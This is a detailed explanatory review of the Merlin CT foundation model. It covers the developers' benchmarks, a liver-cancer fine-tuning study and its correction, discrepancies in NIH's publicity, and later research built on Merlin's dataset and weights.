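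They used 3,599 scans from 2,144 patients, all taken in the portal venous phase, the contrast phase closest to Merlin's training data. Of these scans, 1,713 showed the cancer. Many of the patients in the other 1,886 had fatty liver, chronic hepatitis or cysts, which makes the task more realistic than if they had all been healthy. None had another type of primary liver tumour, however, so the study does not test whether the model can tell one liver cancer from another. Kartika and colleagues divided the patients into groups for training (2,124 scans), validation (799) and testing (676), with no patient in more than one group.

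Kartika and colleagues continued Merlin's contrastive training on their own scans and reports, after using a language model, Qwen3-8B, to split the reports by organ. They trained without tumour outlines or cancer labels, and used the labels only to validate and test the results through zero-shot phrases. The reports presumably name the cancer in many cases, so the diagnosis could still have reached the model through the text.

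They compared full fine-tuning of all 271 million weights with a parameter-efficient version that trained 3.24 million. The latter used LoRA in the text encoder, a similar method called ConvLoRA in the image encoder, and ordinary training for the last layer of each. For comparison, they also fine-tuned BiomedCLIP on the same material. These are the corrected results on the test scans:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
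|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin as released | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Merlin, parameter-efficient | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Merlin, full fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| BiomedCLIP, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The improvement came from fewer false alarms. About 290 of the 676 test scans showed cancer, judging by the reported scores. Merlin as released caught roughly 230 of them but also flagged about 230 scans without cancer. Full fine-tuning cut the false alarms to about 100, but also cut the cancers caught slightly, to about 218. The fine-tuned model therefore still missed about a quarter of the liver cancers and is not ready to screen patients. Kartika and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with labels or outlines do better, and cite a review in which such models averaged a sensitivity (recall) of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.95.

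The two forms of fine-tuning performed about equally well, with 95% confidence intervals for F1 of 0.66–0.74 and 0.67–0.75. The starting temperature mattered more. With full fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.77 at a temperature of 0.07, the usual starting value for such models, 0.82 at 1.0, and 0.75 at 10. The temperatures were compared on the test scans, so the best figures may be slightly too high.

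**The correction.** In the July version, Kartika and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95 and called the results competitive with supervised methods. They had followed Merlin's standard preparation, which pads short scans with empty slices to reach 160. They later noticed that scans with and without cancer tended to have different numbers of slices, so the amount of padding gave a clue to the diagnosis. The model could therefore score well without detecting any tumours.

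They fixed this by cropping the scans around the liver and stretching them to 160 slices instead of padding them, and the AUROCs dropped to 0.79 and 0.82. However, stretching changes the spacing between slices, which was 3 mm in Merlin's training. Any hospital that adapts Merlin could have the same problem with slice counts, but it is easy to check for. If the number of slices alone predicts the diagnosis better than chance, the model can use it too.

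Kartika and colleagues needed only one A6000 graphics card to fine-tune Merlin. Full fine-tuning used about 48 GB of the card's memory, and the model began to overfit, or memorise the training data, within a few passes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning used about 28 GB but needed more training steps.

Liver training also weakened Merlin's existing abilities. On VerSe, the public collection of spine scans, the original model detected fractures with an F1 score of 0.76. After liver training at a temperature of 1.0, the parameter-efficient version scored 0.65 and the fully fine-tuned one 0.31, but at 0.07 the parameter-efficient version scored zero. A hospital that wants a liver-cancer detector should therefore keep the original Merlin for everything else. The parameter-efficient method requires only about 13 MB of extra storage, for 3.24 million weights.

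## What did the developers' own tests show?

A hospital that is thinking of adapting Merlin will first want to know how well the model works as it is. Blankemeier and colleagues tested it on 752 tasks of six types, though 692 of those tasks are phenotypes that they scored together in a single test. These are the main results:

| Type of task | Merlin | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting 30 findings, zero-shot | F1 0.741 | 0.632 for OpenCLIP, fine-tuned on the same data |
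| Predicting 692 phenotypes | AUROC 0.812 | 0.801 for the same image network trained on codes alone |
| Picking a scan's report out of 64 | 69.6% right | 2.1% for BiomedCLIP |
| Predicting six diseases within five years | AUROC 0.757 | 0.71 for the same network without Merlin's training |
| Writing reports | RadGraph-F1 0.293 | 0.008 for RadFM |
| Outlining 20 organs | Slightly behind | nnU-Net, ahead by about 0.006 on the Dice score |

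The team used Merlin unchanged for the first three types and trained it further for the other three. All the results except the last come from Stanford patients. The scores measure how well Merlin reproduces existing reports, codes and outlines. Radiologists did not read the same scans for comparison, so the scores can't show whether Merlin is better or worse than a radiologist.

### Thirty findings

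Blankemeier and colleagues chose 30 findings that vary in size and difficulty, with help from three radiologists. For each finding, they wrote phrases that describe its presence or absence and searched the Stanford reports for those phrases. They took equal numbers of positive and negative cases and checked the labels by hand. They then used the same phrases as Merlin's zero-shot prompts.

Merlin's average F1 score was 0.741 (95% confidence interval 0.727 to 0.755). OpenCLIP, a general image model, scored 0.276, and BiomedCLIP, a biomedical one, scored 0.285, but both work on single slices and neither had been trained on these scans. A fairer comparison is with versions that the team fine-tuned on the Stanford data and gave an extra layer to combine the slices. The best of these scored 0.632. This comparison still favours Merlin somewhat, because Merlin had 100 passes through the training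 data and the fine-tuned versions had 10.

Blankemeier and colleagues do not specify which kind of F1 score they used, and this affects how good 0.741 is. The usual kind is calculated only for the positive cases. On a balanced test, random guessing would then score 0.50, but a model that always answers "present" would score 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Another kind averages the scores for positive and negative cases, which would give the same model only 0.33.

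The comparison models' weak results suggest that the team used the usual kind of score. With the averaged kind, even a model that ignored the scans would get at least 0.33, and OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP both scored lower. With the usual kind, a model could get 0.28 by guessing "absent" about four times in five. Myronenko and colleagues also interpret Merlin's scores as the usual kind.

Merlin's F1 score of 0.741 should therefore be compared with 0.67, the score for answering "present" every time, as well as with 0.50. At the first outside hospital, Merlin scored 0.647, which is below 0.67. A model with that score can still be right more often than one that always answers "present". Suppose 100 scans show a finding and 100 do not, and a model catches 54 of the cases with 13 false alarms. Its F1 score is 0.647, but it is right about 141 of the 200 scans, compared with 100 for always answering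 "present". A hospital would need Merlin's precision and recall for each finding to know which kind of error to expect.

The task is also easier on balanced sets than in ordinary practice, where most findings are uncommon. *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* reports an F1 score of 0.47 for the released model on the full Stanford test set, using newly written phrases.

The labels also limit the result. A search for set phrases finds cases that radiologists described in standard words but may miss those they described unusually or with hesitation, which are probably harder. It could miss many cases. *ORGANIC3D* (2026), which describes another model trained on the Merlin dataset, reports that the released label file leaves 74% of the positive findings unlabelled. That model's developers therefore used language models to extract the test labels again from the full reports.

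Merlin did best on large or conspicuous findings. At the outside hospital, its scores stayed high for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged spleen, ascites, a surgically removed gallbladder and an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta. They were lower for appendicitis, cancer that has spread, enlarged lymph nodes and free air, which is gas that has escaped into the abdominal cavity, often through a hole in the bowel. Appendicitis and free air are emergencies that triage software would need to catch. The low resolution of Merlin's input may partly explain the lower scores, since a small pocket of gas or an inflamed appendix covers few voxels.

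The scans for a 31st finding, spinal fractures, came from the public VerSe collection. Merlin scored 0.767, with a wide interval of about 0.63 to 0.87. However, the team used the fracture annotations to crop the positive scans around the fracture, while it cropped the scans without fractures around their centre. This helped Merlin locate the fractures in a way that would not be possible with a new patient, and the difference in cropping might also have helped it tell which scans had fractures.

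### Tests at other hospitals

Blankemeier and colleagues repeated the findings test on 37,855 abdominal scans from three outside sites, without fine-tuning for these hospitals. Merlin beat the best fine-tuned rival at all three, by 34.4% at a site in another state (6,997 scans) and by 15.7% and 8.9% at two sites in California (25,986 and 4,872 scans). These are relative differences between F1 scores, so a lead of 15.7% does not mean that Merlin was right about 15.7% more of the scans.

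Merlin's lead over the rival models was largest at the site in the other state, where its own score was lowest. Merlin scored about 12% lower there than at Stanford, but the rivals' scores fell by about 25%, to below 0.50. The patients there were older, averaging 62 compared with 54 at Stanford, and nearly all the scans had thick slices. The radiologists also described normal organs in their own words, without a template like Stanford's. That affects both the test's labels, which the team took from the reports, and its prompts, which the team took from the same set of phrases.

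Canon scanners produced 96% of the scans at the larger Californian site, while the Stanford training data included no Canon scans. At the smaller site, the team extracted the labels with a language model, Qwen3-30B, instead of matching phrases. Merlin's lead at both sites is good evidence that it can detect common findings outside Stanford. However, the outside tests on abdominal scans covered only detecting findings and matching scans to reports. Blankemeier and colleagues report no results from other hospitals for phenotypes, five-year prediction or report writing.

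They also tested their linear probes for chest conditions on 6,243 further scans from the smaller Californian site, and trained the same kind of probe on three models built for chest CT. Across 24 conditions, Merlin's average AUROC was 24.7% higher than CT-CLIP's, 14.0% higher than M3FM's and equal to CT-FM's. A hospital with thousands of labelled chest scans could therefore build on Merlin's embeddings, but the test did not measure how Merlin performs on chest scans without a trained probe.

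### Diagnosis codes and future disease

Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin on the 692 phenotypes with more than 20 positive cases among the 5,137 Stanford test scans. Its average AUROC was 0.812 (confidence interval 0.808 to 0.816). According to the main text, the AUROC was above 0.85 for 258 phenotypes and above 0.9 for 102, but the count above 0.9 is 93 in a supplementary table.

The team also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a model's threshold is lowered to catch more cases. Random guessing would score the share of cases that are positive, which averaged 0.031 here. Merlin scored 0.142, between four and five times higher, but at that level most alarms would still be false for a typical phenotype. For the rarest quarter of phenotypes, Merlin scored only 0.050, even though its AUROC was still 0.808.

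For comparison, the team trained other network designs on the same codes. A Swin Transformer reached 0.736, the best ConvNeXt 0.789 and Merlin's own network 0.801. Training on reports as well raised Merlin's score by only 0.011. To check that Merlin's predictions relied on sensible evidence, the team altered two scans to lower its prediction. The changes shrank the fluid around the lung in one scan and the enlarged spleen in the other. This is reassuring for two conspicuous conditions, but many phenotypes have no such visible sign, and Merlin might predict them from a patient's apparent age or general frailty.

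Blankemeier and colleagues fine-tuned Merlin to predict who would develop any of six diseases within five years: chronic kidney disease, diabetes, high blood pressure, ischaemic heart disease, atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease or osteoporosis.

| Disease | Merlin's AUROC | Same network, started from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.74 |
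| High blood pressure | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Osteoporosis | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Merlin was clearly better than the other network for heart disease and osteoporosis but slightly worse for diabetes. The osteoporosis result is plausible because a CT scan shows the density of the spine directly. With only a tenth of the training labels, Merlin averaged 0.708, about the same as the other network with all of them.

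These results rest on few patients with each disease. The training set, 60% of the data, had 69 to 136 positive cases per disease. The test set was 20% of the data, so it would have had about 23 to 45 if the cases were evenly spread. With about 30 cases of kidney disease, an AUROC of 0.77 should be uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the published interval of 0.74 to 0.81 looks too narrow.

The comparisons also included only other image networks. A doctor can already estimate the risk of these diseases from a patient's age, sex, weight and blood pressure, and a scan gives clues to at least the first three. Merlin would be useful for this purpose if it improved on that estimate, but the team did not test whether it does.

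### Matching and writing reports

In the retrieval test, Merlin received a scan and ranked the findings sections of 64 reports by how well they matched it. It put the right one first 69.6% of the time and among the top eight 96.8% of the time. Random guessing would put it first 1.6% of the time. Merlin did about equally well at matching a report to its scan.

Long findings sections might contain accidental clues, so Blankemeier and colleagues repeated the test with the shorter impression sections, which Merlin had not been trained on. Merlin chose correctly 25.3% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but the drop suggests that much of the first result depended on the form of the findings sections. Performance also fell on 7,000 pairs from outside Stanford, where Merlin was five to seven times better than the comparison models. If those models stayed close to guessing, as they had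 at Stanford, Merlin was right only about 8–15% of the time. These results are a reason to test Merlin on a hospital's own reports before using it to search that hospital's archive.

Report writing was Merlin's weakest task of the six. The team measured it with RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings, locations and descriptions in a draft with those in the radiologist's report. Merlin's full drafts scored 0.293. RadFM, the only comparison model, scored 0.008, which makes it a weak baseline.

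The score ranged from 0.167 for the stomach and bowel to 0.805 for the spleen and 0.879 for the adrenal glands. The high scores are probably due largely to the Stanford template. Most patients have normal adrenal glands, so a draft that always described them as normal would usually match the report. Bowel findings vary more, so they are a better test of whether the draft describes the patient.

Blankemeier and colleagues say that Merlin tends to leave out abnormal findings, and in one of their examples it missed gallstones. Their annotated drafts also contain other kinds of error. One draft was for a patient who had recently had a Whipple operation, which removes part of the pancreas. Merlin correctly mentioned the operation but reported fluid beside only one lung when it was beside both. It also recorded the uterus as surgically removed, although the radiologist had described a fibroid in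 it. The radiologist made a mistake too, leaving the template's "normal" under the pancreas.

The draft for another patient was 274 words long, while the radiologist's report was 154. It implied that the gallbladder had been removed and then called it normal, and it described a kidney cyst that the radiologist had not reported. A radiologist would have to check such a draft against the whole scan for missing and invented findings.

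### Outlining organs

For this task the team used 401 scans from the public TotalSegmentator collection, 34 of them for testing. It scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1.

The main comparison was with nnU-Net, a widely used program that adjusts its own settings to its training data. With all 293 training scans, nnU-Net scored about 0.006 higher. With a tenth of them, Merlin scored 4.7% higher on average and did better on 12 of the 20 organs. Its largest lead was 41%, on the prostate, which only the male patients' scans among those 29 or so could have shown. Merlin is therefore worth trying for a hospital with only a few dozen outlined scans, but a hospital with hundreds could simply use nnU-Net.

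The same pattern appeared when the team trained classifiers for the 30 findings. In linear probes on all the training data, Merlin scored 0.641 and the models that work on single slices scored about 0.425. When the team fully fine-tuned every model, the single-slice models rose to between 0.556 and 0.576, only about 8% behind Merlin. A three-dimensional network trained on images alone was 3.5% behind. Google's CT Foundation, a closed model that returns embeddings for scans sent to it, was about 5% behind in linear probes, though Merlin had the advantage of training on Stanford reports.

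Merlin scored higher zero-shot (0.741) than with its probe (0.641), even though the probe was trained on labelled examples. Blankemeier and colleagues attribute this to the link between images and text that Merlin learned in its original training. But they trained the probe for only 10 passes at a very low learning rate, and they do not say whether they scored it on the same balanced cases. Better-trained classifiers might well score higher than zero-shot Merlin.

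### Which parts of the training mattered

The team retrained Merlin with parts of the method removed or changed to find out what each part contributed. The retrieval column gives the share of scans for which the model ranked the correct findings section first out of 64.

| Version | Findings (F1) | Retrieval | Phenotypes (AUROC) | Five-year disease (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin as released | 0.741 | 69.6% | 0.812 | 0.757 |
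| Reports only, no diagnosis codes | 0.730 | 69.2% | – | 0.758 |
| Diagnosis codes only, no reports | – | – | 0.801 | 0.73 |
| Reports not split by organ | 0.656 | 72.6% | 0.814 | 0.757 |
| Random starting weights | 0.698 | 58.3% | 0.786 | – |

Merlin performs nearly as well on findings, retrieval and future disease when trained on reports alone. Adding diagnosis codes raised the findings score by 0.011, and the confidence intervals with and without codes overlap. Starting from weights trained on photographs and splitting the reports each made a bigger difference than the codes, although splitting slightly lowered the retrieval score. A hospital that trains its own model without the codes can skip one of the harder steps, linking every scan to the billing records of the same visit.

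The findings score fell when the team made random changes to the training images, such as rotations, added noise and altered brightness. Such changes are a common way to make image models more robust. The team suspects that in this case they weakened the match between an image and its report, and that they might do less harm with a larger dataset.

More data did help. The team trained Merlin on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the 15,331 training scans and fitted a curve to each result. For findings the curve is:

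F1 = 0.458 × D^0.0524

D is the number of scans with reports. Because the exponent is small, doubling the data raises the score by only 3.7%, for example from 0.741 to 0.768. By this formula, a score of 0.9 would take roughly 400,000 scans. The curves cannot hold indefinitely, because the one for phenotypes, AUROC = 0.479 × D^0.0568, passes the maximum score of 1 at about 424,000 scans. They are useful for deciding whether to collect twice as many scans, but not for predicting how a model trained on a million would perform.

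Blankemeier and colleagues also expect sharper images to help. They name three main limitations of their study: they used a single graphics card, they had few public abdominal CT models to compare with, and report writing and organ outlining need more work.

### Where NIH's account differs

NIH said in its press release that Merlin "exceeded or matched the specialist models across all tasks". That is defensible if a difference of 0.006 in organ outlining counts as a match. The paper's discussion section goes further and claims that Merlin outperformed the single-task models on every task, which the paper's own nnU-Net results contradict. Many of the "specialist models" were networks that the Stanford team trained for the comparison rather than tools that hospitals use.

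The release did not mention that Merlin tends to omit findings from reports. Yee's AuntMinnie news story of the same month, *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, did mention it, as did NIH's second item on 17 March. The second NIH item also said that Merlin struggled to outline organs, which is too harsh because Merlin nearly equalled nnU-Net.

NIH described the chest as "completely absent" from the scans used to train Merlin. But abdominal scans usually include the bottom of the lungs, and the team split the training reports into 12 parts, one of which was "lower thorax". NIH also did not mention the 57,468 chest scans used to train the probes, so readers could easily think Merlin had interpreted chest scans without further training.

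NIH said Merlin was tested on more than 50,000 abdominal scans, but the paper's figures add up to 42,992 from Stanford and the three outside sites, or 49,235 with the chest scans included. NIH's count of diagnosis codes also differs from the paper's.

For five-year prediction, NIH compared Merlin's 75% with 68% for "the other model". With the same training labels, the scores were 0.757 and 0.71. NIH may have taken the 68% from the other model's score of 0.68 with a tenth of the labels, a condition under which Merlin scored 0.71. Or it may have subtracted the paper's relative difference of 7% as if it were seven percentage points. Either way, the release made Merlin's lead look larger than it was.

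NIH made the strongest claims about that result. It suggested in its release that Merlin can detect features that "may be lost to human eyes", and in a later item called them "not detectable by the eyes of trained radiologists". The team never asked radiologists to predict these diseases from the scans. Radiologists can see some of the likely signs, such as thin bones and calcium in the arteries, but may not mention them when they are looking for the cause of a patient's abdominal pain.

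## What have other researchers built with the release?

Some researchers train or test their own models on the Merlin dataset, while others use Merlin's weights as a ready-made encoder. More than a dozen published projects have used the dataset's scans and reports, roughly twice as many as have used the weights. But the weights get about 11,000 downloads a month, which suggests that many people are trying them without publishing anything.

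Two of Merlin's developers, Langlotz and Chaudhari, co-authored several of the projects below, including Merlin Plus, Glyph and the study of data curation. The models from NVIDIA and the French company Raidium came from outside the Stanford group.

### Learning to outline tumours from reports

The largest body of work comes from Johns Hopkins University. Models that outline tumours normally learn from outlines that radiologists draw by hand, which can take 30 minutes each. No public collection has more than 2,000 outlines for any one type of tumour. Radiology reports are far more plentiful, and they usually give the number, size and location of the tumours. *Report Supervision* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, R-Super, that uses this information in place of most of the outlines.

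R-Super works best when given the location of each organ, so the Johns Hopkins group made the first version of *Merlin Plus*. It contains outlines of 44 structures, including organs, blood vessels, ducts and the eight segments of the liver, for the 25,494 scans in the Merlin dataset. AI models trained on more than 14,000 scans at Johns Hopkins drew the outlines. The numbering of the download files stops at 25,456, so a few dozen scans may lack outlines.

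If a report mentions a 20 mm tumour in the head of the pancreas, a language model first extracts these details. The model being trained then maps how likely each voxel is to be tumour. R-Super slides a ball about 20 mm wide across the map, within the head of the pancreas and a 2 cm margin, and chooses the position where the ball contains the highest total probability. A 20 mm sphere has a volume of about 4,190 mm³. If each voxel is 1 mm³, R-Super treats the 3,350 most probable voxels in the ball (80% of the volume) as tumour, ignores the next 670 because the tumour's edge is uncertain, and trains the model to mark everything else as healthy. A second, looser loss compares only the total tumour volume with the report.

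The model's first predictions can be wrong, and R-Super may then reinforce a mistake in one patient. But training penalises the same mistake in patients whose reports mention no tumour, so it should become less common over many scans. The trained model needs only the scan.

To test the method on public data, Bassi and colleagues started with 926 outlined pancreatic tumours from another collection, PanTS, and added 1,848 Merlin scans whose reports mention a pancreatic tumour, plus the same number without one. Adding these scans raised the F1 score on Stanford test scans from 0.67 to 0.78. Sensitivity (recall) rose from 60% to 77%, while specificity, the share of tumour-free patients whom the model correctly clears, fell from 82% to 79%. At Johns Hopkins, a hospital that supplied no training data, the F1 score rose from 0.91 to 0.95 on small tumours and barely changed on large ones, going from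 0.99 to 0.98.

The gain was therefore much larger at the hospital that wrote the reports, partly because the Johns Hopkins scores had little room to improve. The model may also have learned what Stanford's scans look like. The team chose each model's threshold to maximize its F1 score, which probably makes all of these figures slightly too high.

In an earlier and larger experiment, Bassi, Zhou and colleagues trained R-Super on 101,654 scans with reports (*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Tumor Early Detection with More Reports, Fewer Masks*, 2025). About a quarter came from the Merlin dataset and the rest from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The model looks for tumours in the spleen, gallbladder, prostate, bladder, uterus, oesophagus and adrenal glands. Adding the reports to 723 outlines raised sensitivity by 9 to 13 percentage points and specificity by 6 to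 8, depending on the comparison. Bassi and colleagues also say that R-Super beat radiologists on five of the seven tumour types, but this comparison is rough because they took the radiologists' results from older studies of other patients.

### The multi-cancer version of Merlin Plus

In September 2026 the Johns Hopkins and Stanford groups published a version of *Merlin Plus* with 1,153 tumour outlines in nine organs. The adrenal glands have the most (262) and the oesophagus the fewest (54). The outlines cover every scan in the dataset whose report indicates a malignant tumour in one of these organs, and they also cover 325 benign tumours.

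Four radiologists produced the tumour outlines in five months with R-Super's help. The team first trained R-Super on the reports alone, and it drew a draft outline for each tumour. Software then adjusted the drafts to match the reports and flagged the ones it had changed most. The radiologists corrected the flagged drafts, and the team retrained R-Super on the corrections. They ran this cycle three times. In a timing test on 20 scans, outlining small tumours took an average of 3 minutes with a draft and 16 minutes without one, while larger tumours took 18 minutes with a draft and 52 without.

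The team then compared models trained with and without the new outlines. These are average F1 scores for detecting tumours in the nine organs:

| Training material | Stanford scans | Scans from outside Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour present or absent, from the reports | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Outlines only | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Outlines and reports (R-Super) | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The scores are higher outside Stanford only because more of those patients had tumours, which raises precision. R-Super's sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower there (78% and 83%, compared with 80% and 85%). The first row comes from a classifier and the others from models that draw outlines, so the new data does not explain all of the difference between them. The size of the outside test is unclear. The text gives 1,044 scans and the results table gives 2,087, but the larger number is the sum of the positive scans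 for each organ and may count some scans more than once.

R-Super's outlines were much less accurate than its detection. On the outside scans, they had an average Dice score of 0.34 against a radiologist's outlines. However, two radiologists who outlined the same tumours scored only 0.53 against each other, because tumours of the bladder, uterus or oesophagus are hard to see on CT. Doctors normally use other tests to find them.

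The patient identifiers and scan dates in this version also allow a model to learn from several scans of one person, which might improve its outlines. In *RT-Super*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" network on all of a patient's scans and reports, then used its outlines to train a "student" that receives a single scan. Without hand-drawn outlines for training, the student's average Dice score at an unfamiliar hospital was 0.30, compared with 0.16 for ordinary R-Super. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting small tumours.

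### Other models trained on the dataset

Myronenko and colleagues at NVIDIA, working with NIH researchers and others, built NV-Reason-CT, which answers questions about a chest or abdominal scan and explains its reasoning. It connects a three-dimensional image encoder to a language model with four billion parameters. NV-Reason-CT passes each grid cell to its language model along with the cell's position in the body, whereas Merlin's report writer passes the cells as a plain list. Radiologists recorded themselves talking through scans, and the team used the transcripts as training examples and as patterns for rewriting ordinary reports. In the final stage of training, the team rewarded the model for naming the right findings.

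The training set had about 550,000 examples from 70,111 CT images, and the Merlin dataset appears to have supplied abdominal scans for training and a test set. The main results, an F1 score of 0.614 and an AUROC of 0.871, are for chest findings on the CT-RATE collection, so they don't show how much the Merlin scans contributed. In a preliminary study, radiologists reported taking half as long with the model's help.

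Raidium trained Jolia on 74,434 public scans with reports, drawn from the Merlin dataset and two chest collections, CT-RATE and INSPECT. Merlin scans would make up about a fifth of the total if Raidium used Merlin's full official training set. Jolia learns to pick out each body part's features and match them with the relevant text, without needing organ outlines. Merlin's developers had a similar aim when they split the reports by organ.

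Jolia can also write reports, and outsiders have begun to use the Merlin test scans to compare it with other models. In *Request for Merlin test-set report-generation and evaluation script*, a researcher named Jonathan asked Raidium for Jolia's reports on those scans. Raidium posted the reports and named the public scoring program it had used. The file names didn't match Merlin's scan numbers, so Jonathan couldn't pair Jolia's reports with the originals until Raidium corrected the names.

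*Multimodal Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts for 3D Medical Vision-Language Modeling* introduces MedHiVE, from a group led by researchers in Munich and Poland. A mixture of experts is a network made of several smaller networks and a router that sets how much of the input each one handles. MedHiVE has one set of experts for single organs, another for the whole scan, and a third that combines their results. Its developers trained it on more than 25,000 public scans with reports, a description that fits the Merlin dataset. They report that it beat 11 other methods in outlining, classification and detection across six collections of scans.

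### How many of the scans does a model need?

For a hospital that wants to train its own model, the most practical lesson is that choosing scans carefully may reduce the number it needs. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, researchers from Stanford and Munich retrained Merlin's architecture on 4,500 carefully chosen scans and matched the original F1 score of 0.741 on the 30 findings. By the scaling formula from Merlin's developers, that many scans should have given about 0.71.

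They chose scans that resembled a reference set, for which they used the roughly 5,000 validation scans in the Merlin dataset. One program ranked the candidates by how similar their images were to the reference images, and another did the same for the reports. They then combined the two ranks:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + image rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + report rank)

A scan that ranks 50th on both the image and report lists scores 0.018, while one that ranks first on the image list but is missing from the report list scores 0.016. The formula therefore favours scans that match fairly well on both.

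The method also needs the reference scans and their reports, which reduces the saving. A smaller reference set still worked, but with 200 scans the F1 score fell by about 5%. The reference and test scans also came from the same hospital, so the method was selecting scans that resembled the test scans. At a second institution, a model trained on all the Merlin training scans scored 0.689 and one trained on a chosen subset scored 0.700, a difference that could be chance. Adding scans from the second institution to the pool raised the score to 0.710.

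### Merlin as a ready-made encoder

Using Merlin's weights frozen, without further training, saves computing time. *XGLASS* (2026), a study of how to find the slices of a scan that show a given disease, includes a comparison model built on Merlin's embeddings. That model took about six hours on one graphics card, including the time to produce the embeddings, while a three-dimensional network trained from scratch took 22 hours. *Astra* (2026) uses Merlin's encoder in a system that writes reports for both chest and abdominal scans. The encoder does less well on scans unlike its training data. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) found that an encoder trained on chest scans scored higher than Merlin's on such scans. Other researchers have fine-tuned the weights, as Kartika and colleagues did for liver cancer.

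The most ambitious project of this kind, *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), looks for signs of future disease that nobody has defined in advance. Each number in an embedding mixes many properties of the scan, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature then tends to correspond to something a doctor would recognise, such as ascites, an enlarged spleen or calcium in the aorta. The team extracted 343 features from Merlin's image embeddings and another 3,942 from reports and laboratory tests, which they embedded with other models.

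They then tested whether each of the 4,285 features was associated with any of 141 diagnoses that first appeared in the patient's record one to four years after the scan. With 604,185 pairs to test, about 30,000 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They therefore divided 5% by the number of pairs, which gave a stricter threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. Of the 4,463 pairs that passed it, about half (2,251) involved Merlin's image features.

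Holland and colleagues did this first search on 20,391 scans. Merlin's original training and validation sets together contain exactly that many (15,331 + 5,060), so Merlin had probably already been trained on three quarters of them. The tests on other patients are therefore more informative. Of the 4,463 links, 69% were replicated in a separate group from the first hospital and 74% at one outside site. At a second outside site, in another state, 55% of the links from scans and reports were replicated. Two co-authors work at Mayo Clinic in Phoenix, which is probably one of the outside sites, though the results identify the sites only by number.

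Such a link may still have an indirect explanation. Patients with an enlarged spleen were more likely to develop liver cancer later, but cirrhosis can cause both, and the link weakened when the team accounted for cirrhosis. After the team adjusted every link for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, alcohol and up to ten related features, 27% of the links remained. Of the 68 links involving ascites, 54 disappeared, which suggests that ascites mostly indicates how ill a patient already is.

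One image feature was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. The feature was more common in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but that did not explain its links to disease. Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may have learned a sign of disease that doctors have not recognised. An unmeasured difference between the patients could also explain the links. The diagnoses come from billing codes, which can be late or missing.

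Glyph also improved predictions slightly. For 21 diseases, the team compared a model built from risk markers in the medical literature with one that also used ten Glyph features per disease. The average AUROC on held-out patients rose from 0.749 to 0.774, with no significant gain for dementia. Many of the useful features came from blood tests, so Merlin accounts for only part of the improvement.

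Nearly half of the image features linked to later disease did not appear consistently in the radiologists' reports. But people could see one of these features, severely swollen and fluid-filled loops of bowel, when they reviewed the scans. The gaps in the reports therefore don't necessarily support NIH's suggestion that Merlin detects things human eyes miss.

### Companies and hospitals

No company seems to have announced a product based on Merlin. NVIDIA and Raidium have used the dataset, but both released the resulting models for others to download. A company interested in the tumour outlines would need Stanford's commercial licence for the scans and should also check the pending patents on the content of *Merlin Plus*.

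HOPPR, a company that helps developers build imaging software, launched a chest CT model in July 2026. The company trained the model on a proprietary collection of scans from several US sites, according to Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026). It is unclear whether HOPPR also offers Merlin to its customers.

No hospital seems to have reported running Merlin on patients' scans as they come in, even as an experiment. The nearest examples are the liver-cancer study in Taiwan and Glyph's outside sites, where researchers ran the model on stored scans after doctors had treated the patients.

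### The risk of relying on one hospital's scans

Many groups now train on the Merlin dataset, so any peculiarity in it can spread to all their models. The scans date from 2012 to 2018, nearly all are in one contrast phase, and none in the training set came from Canon scanners. They also predate the use in hospitals of photon-counting scanners and deep-learning image reconstruction, both of which change how a scan looks. If several models share a weakness because of these gaps, their agreement on a patient's scan is weaker evidence than it appears.

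Errors in the reports can spread in the same way. Bassi and colleagues deliberately corrupted the tumour details in 10% of their training reports from UCSF, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.05. But those errors were random. If Stanford's radiologists regularly omitted a certain finding, every model trained on their reports would learn to ignore it, and a test based on the same reports would count the omission as correct.

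When many groups use the dataset as a benchmark, testing ideas on the same 5,000 or so scans, some will score well by luck, and those results are the most likely to be published. This matters most for rare findings. In *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* (2026), the Stanford test for abdominal aortic aneurysms had 17 positive scans and 79 negative ones. The six methods had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.87, but with so few cases each value is uncertain by roughly 0.14 either way, so their order means little.

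Groups also divide the data differently. *ORGANIC3D* reports results on 5,109 test scans, while the released labels cover 5,082. According to Myronenko and colleagues, another report-writing study, *Resolution Meets Reduction*, trained on 19,361 Merlin scans, about 4,000 more than the official training set contains. The extra scans may have come from the validation set, which would be harmless if the researchers did not also use that set to tune the model. But anyone who builds on a model trained on the whole dataset and tests it on the official test scans would get a misleadingly high score.

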